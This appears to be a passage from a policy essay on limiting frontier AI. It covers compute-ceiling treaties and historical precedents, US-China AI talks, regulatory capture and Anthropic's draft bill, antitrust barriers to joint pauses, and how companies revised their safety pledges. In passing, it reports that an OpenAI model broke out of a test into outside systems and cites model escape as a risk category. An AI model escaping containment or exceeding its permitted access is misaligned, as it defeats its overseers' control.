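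Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means. Taiwan complicates the draft because it makes most of the chips and China claims it as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. They concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, that the public would lose some benefits of AI, and that the agreement's monitoring powers could help an authoritarian government.

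The AI Futures Project prefers slowing AI development to halting it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The full title adds "Plan A" because the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, compares it to an arms control deal that still lets research on aligning and controlling AI advance.

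Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, discussed the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). According to a summary of the interview, each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others' companies did. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal began. Either each would hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or both would build new data centers in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack on a data center there would be less likely to start a world war than an attack on a rival's own territory.

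In the formula above, destroying the new chips reduces T, because a country that breaks the deal loses much of the computing power it hoped to use. But each government would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and both would have to protect the switches from hackers.

The plan's supporters say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. They estimate that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the 1% outside these data centers would still be 200,000. A country that could gather them in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days.

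According to the summary, a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This is an advantage of slowing down over stopping, since a secret project would eventually overtake open projects that had stopped. But open projects that keep advancing may become dangerous themselves, so a government's choice depends on which kind of project worries it more.

Other designs would leave China out of the most advanced work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes creating an international agency to certify each country's AI regulation and banning exports of advanced chips to countries without certification. The United States and its allies could also carry out the largest training runs together. Allies could negotiate this more easily, but it would give China a strong reason to race.

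### What happened to three earlier limits

Governments have agreed on numerical limits before, with mixed results.

| | Montreal Protocol | Washington Naval Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Use of ozone-destroying chemicals, cut in stages | Tonnage of battleships: 525,000 for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for the US and Russia |
| How others could detect cheating | Air measurements and trade data | Observation of shipyards, without inspections | Up to 18 inspections a year, and exchanges of data |
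| How members could change the limit | Consensus or a vote, binding on all | A new agreement | A new agreement |
| In force | Since 1989 | 1923 to 1936 | 2011 to 2026 |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries, by the end of the 1990s, to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 its members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

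They could do this quickly because the protocol lets them adjust the limit on a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of the members voting can adopt the change, provided it has a majority among developing countries and another among the rest. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

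A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets a two-thirds vote tighten existing limits, would suit a compute ceiling, because a fixed ceiling allows more capable models as algorithms improve. But the two countries that matter, the United States and China, would not let smaller countries outvote them on AI. American law is also an obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the protocol members' decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not enforceable law in the United States. Congress had avoided this problem for faster phase-outs in 1990 by instructing the Environmental Protection Agency to match them. A statute on AI could likewise instruct an agency to match any lower ceiling that the members adopt.

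The Montreal Protocol has lasted mainly because countries gain little by cheating. Chemical companies developed substitutes and made money from them, rich members paid much of the cost for poorer ones, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell. The protocol survived the long delay in detection because a few years of illegal foam production gave nobody a strategic advantage. An AI treaty might not survive a delay of even five months, because illegal training could give a country such an advantage in that time.

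The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set its limits below what navies already had, and its members scrapped dozens of large warships. It held for over a decade because they all wanted to save money, and because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, and not their number, so navies competed by building cruisers just under the 10,000-ton maximum. The United States, Britain and Japan capped their cruiser fleets in 1930.

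The Washington Naval Treaty set Japan's quota at three-fifths of the American one, and Japanese nationalists came to see this as an insult and a danger. In December 1934, after the military had gained influence over the government, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits ended in 1936. A treaty that froze each country's current stock of AI chips would similarly hold China below the United States. MIRI's proposed ceiling on single training runs is the same for everyone, which might be easier to accept, but Chinese leaders would still have to trust the United States not to use its larger stock to exceed the ceiling first.

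New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the best verification of the three. Inspectors visited missile and bomber bases, and both countries met the limits on time in 2018. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. A replacement would have needed a new negotiation and the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. Inspections had shown each country what the other was doing, but they could not make either one want a new treaty. An AI agreement that stayed in force until a member withdrew would at least not lapse because governments on bad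 terms failed to renew it.

### Where the United States and China stand

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments published nearly the same text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), but the American version uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI.

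Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The next round of talks was due that month, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account, described in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, promised in general terms more cooperation on AI. Days earlier, Washington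 had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

Even the warning channel would require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to pass on, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. American companies currently have such a duty only under California law. A working channel could still help a later treaty, because a government that learned quickly of an accident would be less likely to mistake it for an attack or a violation.

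Published accounts of the talks mention no ceiling on training compute and no inspection of data centers. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

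## What AI companies gain or lose by writing the rules

Officials who write or enforce a limit on AI will depend on the companies for much of what they know about the technology, which gives the companies a chance to shape the limit. Economists have spent more than fifty years studying regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

### Why an industry may want regulation

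George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. He pointed out that the agency in charge of American airline routes had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

His explanation is that a few companies share the gains from such rules while the whole public shares the costs. Suppose a rule brings five companies $200 million a year each and costs 100 million households $15 each. The public loses $1.5 billion and the companies gain $1 billion. But each company will pay lobbyists to defend its $200 million, while hardly any household will spend an evening studying a bill to save $15.

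Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains that industries rarely get everything they want because officials need support from voters as well as companies. As an invented example, suppose officials set an industry's price at p above the competitive price, the industry's profit is p(10 − p), and each unit of profit gains the officials one unit of support. If customers ignored the price, the officials would set p at 5, which maximizes profit. If customers withdraw 4p units of support, the officials' best choice is 3. If customers are more attentive and withdraw 8p, it falls to 1. By this reasoning, AI companies should do better on technical clauses that voters never hear about than on questions that make the news.

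In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how groups with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both while talking only about morals. The bootleggers' profit is a reason to check whether the details of a rule serve its stated purpose or somebody's business, but it doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drinking.

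### How one cost can hurt a small firm more

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). It works best with costs that don't depend on a company's size, such as much of the cost of audits and reports.

Suppose a new law costs every covered company $50 million a year, and that two companies each make a profit of 15% on their revenue:

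| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Profit before the law | $7.5 billion | $75 million |
| Profit after the law | $7.45 billion | $25 million |

The law costs the small firm two-thirds of its profit and the large firm less than 1%. If the small firm left the market and the large firm could then raise its prices by 0.2% without losing customers, the large firm would earn an extra $100 million, twice what the law costs it.

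The large firm is about the size of OpenAI, which told investors in September that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so $50 million is less than half its average daily loss. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion that quarter. A cost of this size would give neither company much advantage over the other, but it could matter a great deal to a start-up.

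A compute ceiling restricts the leading companies most and has no effect on a start-up that never planned a training run that large. The concern that rules favor large companies is therefore a better objection to expensive paperwork than to a low ceiling, unless the ceiling lets those companies keep larger models they have already trained.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Anthropic (2026) had published the ideas behind it in June as its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the same thresholds in its summary of the bill.

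Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish a safety framework, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about major safety incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department.

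To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out other harms, such as fraud that uses AI.

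Anthropic's proposed bill would bar any other federal agency or officer from suspending a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that it would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those rules make up most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require.

| Provision | Does it bind Anthropic? | Does it shield Anthropic? | Does it burden rivals? |
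|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, safety framework and reports | A little, since it already does most of this | No | Yes, if they do less now |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Partly, since it can pay them | Yes, the smallest covered firms most |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes, about equally |
| Suspension by a judge | Yes, in extreme cases | Yes, because the test is hard to meet | About equally |
| Ban on suspension by other agencies | No | Yes | No, it shields them too |
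| Overriding of state laws | No | Yes | No, it shields them too |

The draft bill does more to protect the leading companies from government than to protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic has a particular reason to want that protection, because officials switched off its newest models in June with little explanation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. But he considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it gives officials almost no power to write further rules and does not require evaluators to be licensed.

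thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects harsher reactions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says the department would have to show that nothing short of suspension would prevent the catastrophe. He adds that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In his view, the bill would leave people less protected than they are now, because it also appears to stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model.

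Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, correctly replied that the $1 billion and 50-person figures come from California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the same figures in an earlier House draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. But California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, and they are much more demanding as a condition for stopping a model. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

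He also said Anthropic had adjusted its proposal after the summer's incidents. Under the draft, a judge could halt a model that a company uses only internally, and a company would have to report any model that broke out of a test and got into outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July. Cimino also said the bill would not replace export controls. That seems to conflict with the ban on suspension by other agencies, since the government used export controls for the June suspension. A court might have to decide whether officials could do so again.

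### Amodei's position in November

Amodei's position in his November essay differed from the draft. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also said that following the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

The second point agrees with the draft, which Cimino says leaves state liability law alone. The first does not fit it well, because a federal floor would let Illinois keep its yearly audit and make it stricter, while under the October draft Illinois would lose the audit.

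Anthropic's June framework said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, argues that the draft fails this test. Cimino promised to revise the clause on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate how companies shut down models. He also defended having such a clause on the grounds that some members of Congress won't vote for any AI law that leaves the states entirely free. That may be right, but it means Anthropic opened the negotiation by offering a concession its opponents wanted.

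### The case that pacing is a cartel

Some conservative and free-market writers think Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" would create a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, usually to keep prices up.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates what Anthropic promised to do alone from what it wants governments to impose on everyone. Anthropic has to spend money and give up some secrecy to let outside evaluators into its offices, so the article finds that promise credible. Common limits on capability or computing power would also bind competitors, and could help every leading company whether or not the limits made AI safer.

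Suppose a company spends $5 billion to train a model that earns $500 million a month until a rival releases a better one. If that takes eight months, the company earns $4 billion and loses $1 billion. If all the companies agree to wait another four months before releasing better models, it earns $6 billion and makes a $1 billion profit. The delay is worth $2 billion to the company even if nobody uses the time for safety work.

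Customers would wait longer for better models, and few would notice, because people don't miss a product they have never used. Il Foglio compares this to the Phoebus cartel of 1924, in which Osram, Philips and other manufacturers agreed that light bulbs should last 1,000 hours and described the agreement as standardization.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the companies calling for a slower pace are losing money on an expensive race. It compares their plans to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let American industries write codes that limited competition. It also suggests that the real targets are open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models are often much cheaper to use, and their developers could not easily meet rules designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers.

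Il Foglio warns that a company might also use a certificate from a government-approved evaluator as a defense in court, keeping the profits while the public bears more of the risk. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies Yandle's idea to Amodei and describes him as both the preacher and the bootlegger.

An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer, among several possible rules, the one that helps the company, so the critics do not need to show that anyone is lying.

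### Replies to the cartel argument

Supporters of regulation answer first that small firms would be exempt. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no duties under Anthropic's tests. The earlier House draft set lighter duties for firms with more than $50 million in revenue and heavier ones for those above $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

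The exemption protects most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders. A company that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would take on the full $50 million cost for $20 million in additional sales. Lawmakers could ease the jump in costs by phasing in the duties or paying for the first few audits. An exemption also doesn't help a small firm that builds its product on a large company's open model if the law leads that company to stop publishing models.

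Another reply is that lawmakers need the companies' help. Few people outside the companies know how a training run works, what a model does inside the company, or which safety measures slow it down. A rule written without that knowledge might be easy to evade or impossible to follow.

Lawmakers can ask companies for information without letting them write the bill. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas asking about safety incidents. If officials need the companies because they lack expertise themselves, a law that gives officials little power to write rules may keep them dependent.

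The best reply is that a company may sincerely want a rule that it can't afford to follow alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies as agreeing that AI may soon need to slow down and that none of them can slow down alone. Suppose one company in the example above waits four months longer than its rivals. Its old model falls behind, and it loses $2 billion in sales to them before its new one is ready. The same delay therefore leaves the company $2 billion better off if everyone waits and $2 billion worse off if it waits alone. So a company would ask for a common rule whether it cared about safety or only about money.

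Public statements therefore can't show whether a company asking for rules is sincere. Its unilateral actions are better evidence. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A wait that short is about what one would expect from a sincere company under competitive pressure, but an insincere company could also easily accept it.

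The design of the rule is easier to judge. A slowdown aimed at safety would restrict the leaders most, leave room for others to catch up, and keep companies liable for harm. One aimed at profit would lock in companies' current positions, and they would negotiate the timing in private. Il Foglio's remedies follow this division by letting companies share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, but not their costs, development plans or release dates. The cartel argument is therefore strong against a private agreement on timing and much weaker against a public law that sets the same limit for everyone.

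### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare calls a joint pause in developing certain models a hard case, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

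An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise for itself. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, that competition between them is dangerous. If they lost, they could be fined $100 million or more, customers could sue for three times their losses, and executives could go to prison.

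Doubt about antitrust law also discourages cooperation that might be legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, but only models already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust worries may be holding back joint work on unreleased ones. Just Security notes that legal review can deter busy researchers from warning another company about a security problem, and that start-ups are least able to afford it.

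There are lawful ways around the problem. A company may slow down on its own, and others may separately decide to do the same, as long as they have not agreed to. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress to require a pause that they could not lawfully arrange among themselves.

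Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. A waiver that covered only incidents and vulnerabilities would pose little risk to customers. One that let companies discuss when to release their models would give them the power critics fear, so an official should at least attend those meetings and publish what the companies agreed.

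### What AI companies lobby for

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, then affiliated with the research organization RAND, and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues reach the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine control of information. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that favored some goals over others. The study reports the experts' opinions and does not measure how often companies changed a law.

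Since then the companies' spending has grown quickly. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
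| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together these companies paid for 324 lobbyists. Infobae reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose to $2.11 million in the third quarter and OpenAI's to $1.53 million. Meta's stayed at $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The older companies also lobby about privacy, taxes and trade, so their totals overstate what they spend on lobbying about AI.

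POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes an AI safety campaigner as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending figures don't show which side of a bill a company was on or whether it got what it wanted.

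The companies' positions on particular bills are more informative. Before California passed SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI warned lawmakers that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", after a state environmental law that many people blame for blocking new housing. Anthropic supported the bill and said it would formalize what the leading companies already did, according to *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic would therefore have had to change little to comply, but the same was true of its competitors, most of which opposed the bill anyway. If they had mainly wanted regulation to keep out newcomers, they should have welcomed it.

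OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied Congress that spring against a bill that would have blocked those laws. Anthropic has always said it would accept an override in return for a strong federal law, so its October draft reverses its position only if the draft is weak.

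Some companies have also tried to change the text of bills. Issue One says Meta worked behind the scenes this year to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Peltzman's theory would predict this, since few voters follow negotiations over a single clause. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal AI law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Until those methods are developed, the requirements would place little burden on OpenAI.

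Stricter proposals have tended to lose their binding parts. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, and New York repealed its ban on risky releases before the ban took effect. The governors may have agreed with the companies' arguments, so these cases don't prove capture. But together with the fight over SB 53, these cases suggest that companies have so far used their influence mostly to weaken rules, not to build barriers against small competitors.

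Public attention may be making that harder. Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. Meta's reasons aren't known, but one possibility, based on Peltzman's model, is that money buys less once voters start to care about the issue.

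## Whether AI companies have kept the limits they set themselves

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published rules for when they would hold back a model. Competition has made some of these rules harder to keep, so readers can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### What makes a pledge informative

A company may promise to be careful because it is careful, or because customers, recruits and regulators like careful companies. Economists distinguish the two by looking for a costly signal, an action that only a careful company would find worthwhile.

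Suppose delaying a model to make it safer earns any company a reputation for care worth 3 units, and a company that really cares about safety values the added safety at another 4. If a company loses 1 unit by delaying, both kinds of company will accept the delay, so outsiders can't tell them apart. If it loses 5, only the careful company will accept. If it loses 10, neither will, so even a careful company can give way under enough pressure.

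This works only if outsiders can see the delay. Otherwise a careless company can announce one, gain the 3 and carry on working. The company must also be unable to drop the promise quietly. If it can, a careless company will make the promise while keeping it requires no sacrifice and abandon it once it does, which is time inconsistency within a single firm.

Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of being careful. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would take a certain step, seeing the company take it should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. If just 20% of careless companies would take it, the estimate should rise to 82%.

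### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

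Anthropic faced an early test in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei delayed the launch by almost a week for further tests, which showed the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. He called the decision painful, but a week is a short delay, and only Anthropic judged the results.

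In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter level 3 safeguards in its safety policy to Claude Opus 4, although it wasn't certain the model needed them. This is the clearest case of the policy working as promised. But Anthropic had already loosened the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic released Opus 4 without the detailed warning tests that this definition was supposed to include. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

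Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic lists this change in the version history on its website, where it also acknowledges several shortfalls in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. It deserves credit for reporting these lapses, but outsiders know about them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

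### The end of the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and explains that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry-wide measures. Two promises to delay remain. They cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year:

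- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, as an April revision made explicit, but it has not promised to.

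Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also left the matter unclear, and such studies take so long that newer models are out before they finish.
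- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. A statement that Firstpost quotes from Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

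These are serious reasons. Anthropic notes that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Dropping the promise openly was more honest. But Anthropic also acknowledged that careless rivals had not yet overtaken a company that paused. It therefore gave up the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so nobody will know whether it would have kept the promise in that situation.

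*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defends the change by arguing that the promise was never as firm as it looked. The post points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a good defense against the charge of deception, but it also means that the promise was weak evidence from the beginning.

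Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a more general case for revisable promises. He argued that researchers might need decades to understand AI risk properly, so companies should publish rough rules early and improve them, as they do with products. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on the first measure, with five versions of its rules between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when it adopted version 3.4. But correcting a test is different from removing the duty to stop. Frequent revision can help a company learn, but it also prevents others from relying on the rules.

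Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. He asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The chief executive and one designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if its argument for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

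California's law does not fill this gap. It lets the state fine a large developer for departing from its published safety framework. But Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, so state officials would probably hold the company to that document instead of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that still rated critical.

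Under a clause added in the April 2025 revision, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The public announcement makes this better than a silent exception. But OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met, and one careless competitor would be enough to start the process. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

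Competition can also weaken a safety framework without any formal change, because a promise to test before release does little if meeting the release date takes priority. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the top level, critical, in cybersecurity, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a critical model until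 it had specified suitable safeguards. The August pause suggests that the framework had some effect. But OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough, and it began releasing the model within a month of the warning.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, relies on early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. In a February 2025 revision, Google said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The next month it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the first safety document about three weeks later. Google disclosed only after the release that the model had set off an early warning for hacking ability. The framework did not require a halt at that point, and Google responded by testing more often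 and speeding up its work on safeguards.

By early 2025, both OpenAI and Google had made parts of their safety rules depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic's change a year later brought it closer to their position.

### The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

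That is among the strongest promises any AI company has made, but each signatory defines "intolerable" for itself. The deadline was easier to check, and several companies missed it. xAI published a draft in time, but it covered only future models that the company had not started to develop. xAI promised a final version within three months but missed that date, and it released Grok 4 in July 2025 before finishing the framework in August.

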